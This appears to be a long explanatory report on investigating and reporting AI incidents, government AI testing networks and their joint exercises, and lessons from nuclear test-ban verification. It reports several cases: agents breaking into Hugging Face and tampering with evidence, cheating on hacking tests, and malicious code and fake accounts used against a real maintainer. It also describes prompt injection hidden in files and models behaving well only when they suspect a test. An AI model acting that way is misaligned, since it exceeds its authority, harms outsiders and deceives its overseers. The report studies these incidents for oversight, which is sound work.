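The agents had little chance of succeeding honestly on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. That is a good reason to remove impossible tasks from tests, but it is not much reassurance about the agents, because people will also give future agents impossible tasks, usually by accident.

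METR also searched for agents that tried to warn a human. It found none, though between three and six briefly considered it. A company that relied on its agents to report one another would therefore have received no warning. One agent decided to avoid the attack because the attack was malicious.

Most of these findings depend on AI analysis. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If the average was three million, a person reading eight hours a day would have needed about a century of working days to read them all. The investigators therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and once failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR did not catch the model lying but could not be confident that it would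 have noticed if the model had lied.

Checking part of the work with a model from another developer would improve the investigation. Both models might still make the same mistake, but an investigator could focus on the transcripts where the models disagreed.

### What crash investigators can demand

Airlines work under rules that give investigators much more power. Under the international convention on civil aviation, accident investigations are meant solely to prevent other accidents, not to assign blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates accidents.

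An airline must notify the NTSB immediately after an accident, and after certain failures that hurt nobody, such as a fire in flight. It must also preserve the wreckage and the records. Investigators can inspect the airline's property and subpoena documents and testimony. The airline and the aircraft's manufacturer help establish the facts because they know the aircraft best, but they cannot edit the board's conclusions, and their lawyers cannot take part. In return, nobody may use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The NTSB makes recommendations but cannot fine anyone, and a separate agency enforces the rules.

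METR had no legal powers, so it depended on OpenAI to provide evidence voluntarily. That made the investigation weaker in four ways.

No one was required to report the break-in to investigators. An article in Fortune (2026) argued that if the companies had kept quiet, no independent institution would have discovered this incident and similar ones. That is true of what happened in May and June, when agents were misusing OpenAI's equipment and only OpenAI could see it. It is slightly overstated for the break-in, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and found traces of OpenAI's systems when it investigated.

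OpenAI's transcripts were less precise than a flight recorder, which shows when each event happened. They gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate those. OpenAI reported that it preserved the storage from the software store it took offline on 5 July, but it also told METR that switching to a new store had erased the earlier messages. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch. A rule on preserving evidence would have made clear what OpenAI had to keep.

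Unlike an NTSB investigator, METR needed OpenAI's agreement to obtain evidence. On 3 August, METR proposed a broader set of data, but OpenAI chose to proceed without it because assembling it would take time. OpenAI reversed that decision nine days later, after its own check showed how much data was missing.

Finally, there was no process for learning from the break-in that was separate from assigning blame. OpenAI's outside security experts, including CrowdStrike, worked for its lawyers. Companies often arrange investigations this way so they can keep the experts' work out of court. This is a sensible precaution when a lawsuit is possible, but it gives other developers less to learn from.

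Aviation's procedures would also need changes to work for AI. An NTSB investigation often takes a year or more, which suits aircraft that fly for decades but not AI models. METR published its account four weeks after it reached its agreement with OpenAI. The procedures would also have to account for AI agents tampering with the evidence, as the agents METR was studying had tried to do.

### The warning before the crash

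A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, so investigators can learn from it before anyone gets hurt. In December 1974 a Trans World Airlines jet approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake on the same approach and survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached Trans World.

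The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the space agency NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send it confidential reports of mistakes and hazards. NASA removes their names and publishes the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. NASA runs the system because pilots might not admit mistakes to the agency that can take away their licences.

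*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) studies nine safety-critical industries and discusses the main choices in designing a reporting system for AI. Its working definition of an incident includes near misses. It compares systems run by regulators with those run by other agencies, and considers who should report, whether reporting should be compulsory, and what should happen after a report.

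OpenAI had its near miss on 27 June. Staff knew that agents were using an improvised message board during a hacking test, and as far as they could tell, no outsider had been harmed. If other developers had heard about it, they could have looked for message boards in their own systems. OpenAI might also have taken the discovery more seriously if someone had been required to write it up for an outsider.

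### Why the law did not require a report

Several places already have laws on reporting AI incidents. In September 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published Zaheed Kara's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which examines the gaps in those laws.

California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Under California's law, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer can also trigger a report, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This threshold excluded an attack by hundreds of agents on a real company. The state would want that sort of evidence before anyone died, even though it could reasonably decide not to collect reports of every software fault.

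OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities, but Kara points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation, or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. A regulator could therefore have nobody to check a company's report, and the company's competitors could learn nothing from the incident.

In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argued in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the incident showed a need for stronger information-sharing requirements. After METR published its report, they called for a new federal agency to investigate AI companies, according to Common Dreams.

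### A reporting system in seven parts

Kara makes seven recommendations, which work best together. Two determine what developers must report to the authorities: near misses would count, and the rules would cover incidents during training, testing and internal use as well as after release. The break-in shows why both are necessary. A law that required reports of near misses only in released products would not have covered anything OpenAI's agents did in May and June.

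Authorities would also specify what data developers must preserve and require more reliable attribution, meaning ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever is running it. Hugging Face went a week without confirmation of whose agents had attacked it, but the victim of a faster attack might need to know within minutes whom to call.

Independent investigators would then examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Afterwards the developer would have to plan repairs, and someone would check that it made them and pass the lessons to other companies. The remaining recommendation is to test a safe harbour, which would protect companies from some penalties if they reported early and candidly. NASA's system suggests that this can work, but an AI company that reports a mistake may be risking a product worth billions of dollars, where a pilot risks a licence, so it might need a bigger incentive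 to report or a bigger penalty for not reporting.

The hardest part is deciding what counts as serious. METR has suggested that companies log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones more deeply, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder. Applied to OpenAI's case, the levels might look like this:

- An agent tries to reach the internet and fails, as one did on 8 May. The company logs it.
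- An agent succeeds, as on 26 May. The company reports it within a few days.
- Agents take administrator control of a company system, as staff discovered on 5 July. Outside investigators come in, and similar tests stop until they agree that it is safe to resume.

At the third level, the rule on stopping would have mattered more than the investigation. Agents attacked Hugging Face within a week of that discovery, too soon for most investigators to finish. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests after two days, before its leaders understood what the agents had been doing.

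### Incidents outside the leading companies

Even a strict rule for frontier developers would miss many incidents. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) criticise New York's RAISE Act, which covers models according to the money and compute used to train them. They would give more weight to a system's autonomy, the tools it can use and where people deploy it.

Matias and Zhang's best example comes from the University of Toronto. In June 2026, researchers there showed that AI models anyone can download and run locally could power a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one computer to the next. The worm could adapt its strategy as it spread. A developer can't watch what happens to a model on other people's computers, so it may have no incident to report. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including businesses that build agents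 from someone else's model and businesses that use those agents.

A duty that broad would be hard to enforce. By early 2026 people had downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools, and many of the tools' makers have no compliance department. It might be better to require reports from large developers and large users, and to give everyone else a simple way to report voluntarily. Matias and Zhang also recommend reducing the burden of filing, which would help get reports from small firms that have little to gain from reporting.

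They also warn that training can reward a model for misleading investigators as well as testers. METR had to allow for this possibility in both the agents it studied and the model it used to study them.

### Access, money and skill

Besides investigating incidents, outside evaluators test models before release and review companies' safety claims. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), a story for American public radio, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding this work, but that there are doubts about both the science and the evaluators' independence.

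Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that letting evaluators in does not guarantee useful results, though companies often offer access as proof of openness. For example, by its second visit METR had hundreds of unedited transcripts and the cooperation of OpenAI's staff, but it still lacked records of most of the relevant activity. Its results were useful because it measured how much was missing and included that in its draft.

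A more familiar problem is that auditors depend on the companies that pay them, as those hired under the White House accord will. METR avoids this by refusing payment, but it still depends on the companies for access. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), assessing a proposed framework for governing frontier AI, suggested that with only about five frontier laboratories, government-run assessments might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. That seems right for the most serious investigations, provided the government pays enough to attract people with the necessary skills.

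Skilled investigators are scarce. METR sent three to study more than a thousand agents, and Britain's AISI also intends to have METR review an incident in one of AISI's own tests. If companies and governments keep relying on the same small organisation, they will all miss what it misses, and it will have fewer people left to check its own work.

Outside evaluators can cause incidents too. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, built a simulated target and gave it a company name it thought was fictional. The name matched a real internet domain, which the firm's usual check for existing names had not found, and the test had internet access switched on. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that most test runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful, models tried to break into the real site.

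The mistake was small, but it shows why reporting rules should cover evaluators as well as developers. A firm that sells tests to AI companies has commercial reasons to keep quiet about an accident. Irregular published its account anyway, but another evaluator might not, particularly if its client preferred silence.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would put evaluators inside frontier laboratories, require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. He opposed a general pause but suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one.

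An evaluator who worked at OpenAI every day might have noticed the message board in May, or asked why the test was continuing after the alarm on 27 June. METR arrived more than a month later and could not examine those decisions. In the nuclear industry, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations at least two inspectors at each operating power plant, and moves them after at most seven years so that they do not become too close to the people they inspect.

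David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable. Anthropic can afford risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a small competitor, and its staff would strongly influence the technical details of any law. If the rules applied to every company that trained a model, they could protect the leading developers from new rivals.

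But the plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own training runs, which would be an odd request from a company that only wanted to hold back competitors. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of regulatory capture by limiting the rules to the most capable models and having the government appoint and pay the evaluators. They could also give evaluators the right to publish without the company's approval, which METR did not have. If Anthropic supported the plan on those terms, Sacks's charge would be much harder to defend.

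## The international network of government AI testing institutes

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Its staff run their own experiments, whereas the International AI Safety Report summarises other people's research. Britain and the United States set up the first two institutes in November 2023, and other governments soon followed. Ten institutes now belong to a network that tries to make their results comparable.

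### How the network lost the word "safety"

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 by its members, who come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) describes a forum for technical experts to work on research, testing, shared guidance and helping more countries take part. Its commitments are loose, since members "plan to" work towards common practices and will share results "as appropriate". Members cannot bind one another, and the network has no authority over any AI company.

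In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and changed the network's name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The British and American institutes, the two oldest, had already changed their names. In February 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security", which observers took as a sign that it would leave subjects such as bias and free speech to others. That June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose mission included protecting American technology from needless regulation by foreign governments. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* describes measurement as something American companies and consumers rely on to adopt and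 benefit from AI. In October 2026 the government renamed the American centre again, with "Super Intelligence" in the new name.

The network's founders wrote about minimising harm, but by 2026 its members were writing about "confident adoption". Their joint work changed less than their language, because they had concentrated on testing methods from the beginning. The United States still belongs to the network, although it voted against the UN panel's members and declined to back the International AI Safety Report. The network's modest new purpose may have helped keep it in. The United States missed the third joint test, but its standards agency, NIST, published the members' agreed practices in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

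China is not a member of the network. Chinese research institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in 2025 as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. Chinese and Western scientists also meet at the International Dialogues, and the United States and China have a narrow agreement on AI incidents. None of these channels is known to include joint model testing. The network's members can download and test an open-weight Chinese model without anyone's permission, but they have no regular way to compare methods with Chinese testers.

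### Three joint tests

The network has published three joint testing exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) works out what each member did in them and identifies no later exercise.

| Exercise | Models | Tests | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading, languages | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages; hacking | Singapore, Britain, Australia, Japan |
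| July 2025 | Several models, mostly unnamed | Agents given tasks involving fraud, private data and hacking | Singapore, Britain, Australia, France, South Korea, EU |

The first exercise was a practice run in which three institutes gave the same model the same easy school maths problems. Their scores differed by more than five percentage points. They exchanged code, read the model's answers together and traced the gap to different limits on answer length and different ways of picking out the final number from the text. A model can reason correctly and still get no credit if the limit cuts it off before the last line or the marking software reads the wrong figure. After the institutes fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 percent to 96.2, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International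 Testing of Foundation Models*.

For the second exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as violent crime, privacy and piracy. Singapore ran the language tests. A separate AI model, called the judge, marked each answer from the two tested models as acceptable or unacceptable, and then people fluent in the language marked it too. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the human markers accepted 85 percent of one model's answers and 74 percent of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English, and they were weakest against jailbreaks.

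These averages overstate the judge's reliability. It disagreed with the human markers on 18.9 percent of Japanese answers and 15 percent of Telugu answers. Most often, it passed an answer that began with a warning and then helped anyway. For example, when asked about DNA-testing a named person's lock of hair, a model mentioned legal concerns but also explained what the test would need. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human marker rejected it.

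Local knowledge also helped Canadian testers notice that a prompt about infringing the copyright in T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land" made no sense in Canada, where the copyright had expired. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), Britain ran the hacking tests in this exercise, and members saved much of the work of reconciling results by agreeing on the prompts beforehand.

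In July 2025 the members moved on to testing agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks on fraud and private data, which the agents attempted in nine languages. Some tasks were explicit requests for criminal acts. Others included a malicious instruction hidden in a file the agent had to read. Still others were innocent but easy to mishandle, such as posting a batch of messages when one contained a password.

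On average, one model passed about 46 percent of the tasks and the other about 23 percent. These figures overstate how dangerous the agents were, because an agent could also fail by refusing an innocent task or being unable to use its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the innocent tasks. The AI judges were usually too lenient and did worse than in the previous exercise, disagreeing with people on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

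### When the score depends on the tester

Many proposals for AI safety rules, including the Dialogues' London statement, would require developers to act once a model reached an agreed level of ability. If two governments measured ability differently, they could disagree about whether a model had reached that level, and its developer could cite whichever result it preferred.

In the 2024 pilot, British, Singaporean and American testers gave Llama a harmless reading test that includes unanswerable questions. With the British testers' basic instructions, it scored 73.3 out of 100. Singapore's testers added four worked examples, and it scored 77.5. The American testers told it to reason step by step and spent more time refining detailed instructions, and it scored 82.7. If scores above 80 had indicated danger, only the American testers would have reported it. Their approach is the right one for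 a test of dangerous abilities, because a criminal would also look for the instructions that worked best.

The number of attempts can matter even more. In the hacking half of the 2025 exercise, two models had ten attempts at each of 79 tasks from a set called Intercode. One of them, Model F, solved 45 of the tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. It must have solved the remaining 34 every time or never. Suppose a rule calls a model dangerous if it can solve half the tasks:

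- If a task counts only when every attempt succeeds, Model F's score is at most 34 out of 79, or 43 percent, and it is under the line.
- If one success in ten is enough, its score is at least 45 out of 79, or 57 percent, and it is over the line.

Both verdicts come from the same test runs. The second method suits an attacker who can retry without consequence, while the first more closely fits one whose first failure sets off an alarm. The rule would have to specify which kind of attacker it addresses.

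In the same exercise, rewording the agents' instructions had no significant effect. Neither did taking away one of their programming tools, probably because another tool could do the same work. The choice of test mattered most. Both models did much worse on Cybench, a set of professional-level hacking problems, than on Intercode. A threshold of "half the tasks" would therefore mean little without the name of the test.

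The testers also doubled the amount of text an agent could read and write on each task, from 2.5 million tokens to 5 million, but the agents completed hardly any more tasks. This result may not hold for better models, which can make use of a larger budget that gave older ones little benefit. In July 2026 Britain's institute warned that lower-budget tests could understate what new models can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

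The write-ups disagree in one place. Seah and colleagues found that raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, hurt Model E but not Model F. The summary in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reverses the two models, so someone who read only the summary could have tuned the wrong one.

### The July 2026 guidance

The members completed their first guidance document in July 2026 and met that month in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) is for outside evaluators who run existing tests and use software to mark the answers. It builds mostly on an American government guide, so the United States still influences the network's methods.

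The advice is for evaluators to first write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. They should then check that the questions are not too easy and not in the model's training data, since a model trained on the answers will score too high.

Next they find the settings that bring out the ability they want to measure, a process called elicitation. The members warn against tuning a prompt on the same questions that produce the final score, because the prompt may end up working only for those questions. They recommend dividing the questions into three groups:

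- two to five questions for a first look at how the model behaves;
- about 70 to 80 percent for trying out prompts and settings;
- the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final score, which nobody looks at beforehand.

Evaluators should start with small runs to find faults and repeat each question to see how much the answers vary. They should report the uncertainty in the score and whether the model's safeguards were on, and compare a sample of any AI judge's marks with human marks. They should also keep complete records of inputs, outputs and settings. Such records allowed the three institutes to find their mistake in 2024.

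Reading those records also helps catch cheating. On 21 July Britain's institute reported that all five frontier models in a set of hacking tests had tried to cheat, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The guidance recommends using software to scan for cheating, and turning off internet access unless a test needs it.

The network's members did not settle whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice or what an evaluator with little money should do first. France's institute has since suggested starting with the decision the test will inform, and running a light version to see whether there is anything to investigate, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada's institute addressed disclosure in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which favours openness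 about methods but would hold back details that could help someone build a weapon or break a safeguard.

The document is sensible but narrow. It doesn't cover how to test agents, try to break safeguards, test how a model tends to behave, or interpret results. An evaluator who follows every step will get a reliable score but no advice on whether it is alarming. The members finished this guidance in the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and they plan to cover agents next.

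### The accident at Britain's institute

On 28 July 2026, security staff at Britain's institute noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine test of AI agents' hacking abilities. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters to see what they could do. One of the agents, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

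The institute had run the test 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, according to Cyber Daily. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* attributes most of them to Mythos 5 and some to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no harm.

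Staff began investigating within an hour of noticing the problem, and the institute published an account a week later. That was a good response, but a passage from the technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), shows that the problem had begun on 25 July. A public institute with expert staff had left agents on the open internet with their filters off, and for up to three days nobody saw what they were doing.

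On 1 October AISI published an update on security changes to its tests of frontier models and acknowledged that there was more to do. It has also begun using simulations to check whether models attempt unauthorised attacks. In these simulations, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks on software suppliers more often than the company's earlier models.

A tester can reduce the danger by putting a copy of a real website inside the sandbox, or by letting agents reach only a short list of addresses. Both make the test less realistic, and an agent may notice. Having a person watch any run that combines internet access with disabled filters would keep the test realistic. Watching thousands of runs would be expensive, but few tests need that combination.

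### How test recognition distorts results

The institute later replayed the incident and told the model that its target was a real person unconnected with the test. This did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear whether they are safer or behave well only when they suspect a test.

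A model can also look worse if it recognises a test. In the 2025 exercise, testers told an agent to invent an identity and use it to apply for an American social security number. It complied, describing the task as a simulation and advising responsible use. If it complied because it thought nobody could get hurt, the result overstates how readily it would help a real fraudster. In the English tests, Seah and colleagues counted at least two such cases for one model and five for the other. They attributed much of this to unconvincing props, such as a fake code-search tool that couldn't handle ordinary search terms.

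Better props will help, and so will the guidance's advice to report every case in which a model mentions being tested. But a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, and the members list measuring this unspoken awareness as an open problem. The problem matters less for tests of capability, because a model that writes a working attack has shown that it can, whether or not it knows it is being tested. Tests for misalignment have to establish whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance, which UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls a significantly harder problem. If a model knows it is in such a test, its good behaviour is very little evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

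### Testing without the power to stop a release

The institutes depend on developers for access to new models. Britain's institute has tested models before release, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, which it could test only because Anthropic provided it. Anyone could download the models named in the first two joint exercises. These are sensible models to practise on because no company has to trust ten governments with an unreleased product. But a testing method that worked on Llama 3.1 may not work on a model that recognises when it is being tested.

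Members' resources also differ widely. Canada's institute has 50 million Canadian dollars for five years, less than Britain's institute spends in one year. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing results. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the 2025 exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring system. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the testers best placed to notice their errors had little control over the tools.

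Money does not fully explain why Kenya has no documented model runs, because Canada has none either, and the records do not show whether either country wanted to do more. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least part of an exercise. Their main concerns are fairness and independence, but accuracy is an equally good reason. The pilot's scoring mistake was found because separate teams had run the same test. Having one institute do most of the runs is cheaper, but it makes such mistakes easier to miss. As a reasonable compromise, each member could rerun a random tenth of the tasks on its own computers.

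The network could not delay a model's release even if its tests were perfect. One member, the EU's AI Office, can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers. But those powers come from European law, so the other nine members cannot use them.

The United States has chosen voluntary testing. President Trump ordered a framework on 2 June 2026, and the White House had completed it by early August, probably much faster than Congress could have passed a law. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework invites American developers to have their most advanced models tested for hacking ability before release. Companies may also be more willing to show testers a model with its safeguards off if they do not expect to be punished for the result.

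But the developer with the most worrying model has the most reason to decline to take part, and a developer that does take part can apparently release its model whatever the score. The framework covers hacking, so a good result would provide no information about biological weapons or loss of control. The government could make the framework more useful while keeping it voluntary, by announcing in advance what score it would consider worrying and naming companies that refuse the test.

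## How seismologists prepared the nuclear test ban, and verification for AI

Government institutes test the models that developers show them. If rival countries agreed to limit AI development, each would also want to know what the others were building in secret. They would need verification, which means using evidence all sides accept to check that everyone is keeping a commitment. Seismologists worked on verification for a nuclear test ban for almost two decades before diplomats began negotiating the treaty that uses their work.

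### The Conference of Experts

By the mid-1950s, fallout from nuclear tests in the atmosphere had alarmed people around the world. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that technical experts study how to detect violations of a ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, first objected that a ban was a political matter, not a scientific one, but agreed a month later. The two governments had different ideas of what the meeting was for. As Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, explain, the Soviets thought a treaty would follow as a matter of course, while the Americans wanted to find out whether one was feasible. (CTBT stands for Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.)

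The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* describes a single Western team facing four delegations from the Soviet bloc. The experts readily agreed that instruments could detect explosions in the air and the oceans. Underground tests were harder because a deep explosion may release only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

The experts accepted only one way of telling an underground explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at each distant station should first move up. An earthquake first moves the ground up at some stations and down at others. But the first movement from a small event is easily hidden by background noise. The experts also had data from just one underground nuclear explosion, an American test the previous September with the force of 1,700 tons of TNT (1.7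 kilotons).

The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts around the world. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events as small as one kiloton would take about 650 posts. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested a compromise of ten ships and 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismic sensors. Penney thought this network could identify 90 percent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. The conference recommended a system based on his plan.

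Inspectors would have had to visit the sites of the remaining 10 percent of events. The Soviets expected about 20 such events a year and the Americans about 100. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, inspectors would have had to search 40 to 80 square miles on each visit, because the instruments could not locate an event more precisely.

The experts left open who would order an inspection. Western delegates wanted every unidentified event to trigger one. The Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

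### An estimate that was badly wrong

Formal negotiations opened on 31 October 1958. In January the chief American delegate told his Soviet counterpart that new tests in Nevada had shown that detection was harder than the experts had thought. The network could identify 90 percent of events only above about 20 kilotons, rather than above five. This conclusion rested largely on two explosions, because the data from the other six in the series were not good enough.

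Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew the real number was about zero.

Romney's figure combined several estimates, and they erred in the same direction. He thought there were about 20,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more each year, where the later count is about 7,500. He thought a dense network could reliably detect events only down to magnitude 4 to 4.5, where the later figure is 3 to 3.5. To convert an explosion's yield in kilotons (Y) into a magnitude (m), he apparently used this formula:

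m = 3.9 + ⅔ log₁₀ Y

This makes a magnitude of 4.75 equivalent to about 19 kilotons. Later measurements put the yield for that magnitude at about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet test site. A Soviet test would therefore have been much easier to detect than Congress had been told.

The Soviets handled the new data no better, refusing to consider it because the Americans had not used the exact instruments the conference had specified. When American scientists presented a theory of how a country might hide a test, Soviet officials asked why a government that wanted a treaty was studying how to cheat. The two sides also quarrelled over who would staff the control posts. According to *Deadlock at Geneva*, a newspaper report from February 1959, the Americans and British insisted on international crews, while the Soviets asked how they could be sure these crews would not falsely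 accuse them.

In 1963 the three governments banned tests everywhere except underground. They never settled the inspection question, although Pugwash scientists had suggested sealed automatic stations as a way to resolve it. Over the next thirty years, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s, even without the network proposed in Geneva, seismologists could monitor a full ban as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. With that network, they could have done about ten times better. Diplomats had treated a temporary shortage of data as a permanent limit. They had also asked scientists whether detection was good enough. Seismologists can estimate how many tests a network will miss, but how many missed tests a country can accept is a political question.

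The dispute benefited seismology. A government panel recommended spending about $18 million a year on the field, up from about $0.7 million, and the government largely followed its advice. The money paid for about 125 standardized seismic stations around the world, whose records later helped support the theory of plate tectonics.

### Twenty years of rehearsal

On 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal for an Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts. Governments nominated its members, mostly seismologists, to work out how countries could cooperate to detect and identify seismic events. They were not asked whether to ban tests or whether anyone was cheating. According to the CTBTO, the organisation now preparing for the treaty, the group kept the idea of a ban alive when governments lacked the will to negotiate one.

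The group designed a system on paper and then tried it in three large technical tests. In the first, in 1984, scientists exchanged basic measurements, such as the time a wave arrived and how strong it was. They sent these over the telecommunications network that weather services use, according to a progress report to the Conference on Disarmament. In the second, in 1991, they also exchanged full recordings of the ground's movement, which data centres in several countries analysed. The Soviet Union, which had been suspicious of foreign crews in 1959, had itself proposed sharing such recordings in 1986.

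The third test rehearsed the whole system under realistic conditions. It began full-scale operation on 1 January 1995, according to Ringdal (1996). Treaty negotiations had already begun, and the diplomats had instructions, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, to take the group's work into account. Ringdal credits the group with making seismic monitoring the most developed of the methods then under discussion.

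The treaty they finished in 1996 provides for 321 monitoring stations (Dahlman, Mackby and colleagues, 2002, *Cheaters beware*). Of these, 170 are seismic, almost exactly the number of posts Penney had suggested. Fifty of the seismic stations send data continuously to an international data centre in Vienna, and the other 120 send it on request. The remaining stations detect sound waves in the oceans and the atmosphere or sample the air for radioactive material.

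The data centre gives its data to all member states and leaves it to their governments to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. Any member state may request an inspection, which needs 30 votes in a council of 51 members, so no single state can veto it. The network has detected all six tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017.

### Why the treaty is still not in force

The treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. All 44 had nuclear reactors when the diplomats drew up the list. India objected to the text and blocked it in Geneva, so the treaty's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. The United States was the first to sign, but the Senate rejected ratification in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. China has signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification on 8 November 2023, according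 to the CTBTO's *Frequently asked questions*.

Some American senators doubted that the monitoring network could detect very small tests, and better instruments might have persuaded a few of them. Others wanted to keep the option of testing in case American weapons became unreliable, an objection that no monitoring system could resolve. According to *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, an encyclopedia article, states that have not ratified the treaty usually blame a rival's failure to ratify or regional instability.

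The seismologists had shown that countries could catch a violator, but this didn't make the countries want a ban. Negotiators still agreed on a global monitoring system in less than three years, because the seismologists' work had already produced most of the seismic part. The stations have operated ever since under a preparatory commission, even though the treaty has not entered into force.

### What AI could copy

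Governments nominated the scientists, so officials trusted them to say whether the system would work. Members also stayed for a long time. NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological institute, supplied the group's scientific secretary for all twenty years. A company's AI experts are likely to change jobs several times in that time.

Sharing raw recordings let any country repeat the analysis. If scientists had been able to do this with Romney's estimate in 1959, they might have corrected it within months. The trial runs exposed problems while no treaty depended on the results. The network of AI testing institutes has done something similar in three joint exercises. American and Soviet scientists both took part in the seismologists' trial runs, but China does not belong to the AI network.

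The narrow mandate did the most to keep the group together, because a government that opposed a ban could still send a seismologist to discuss data formats without conceding anything. But a group with such a mandate can spend decades improving its methods while governments use the unfinished research as a reason to wait.

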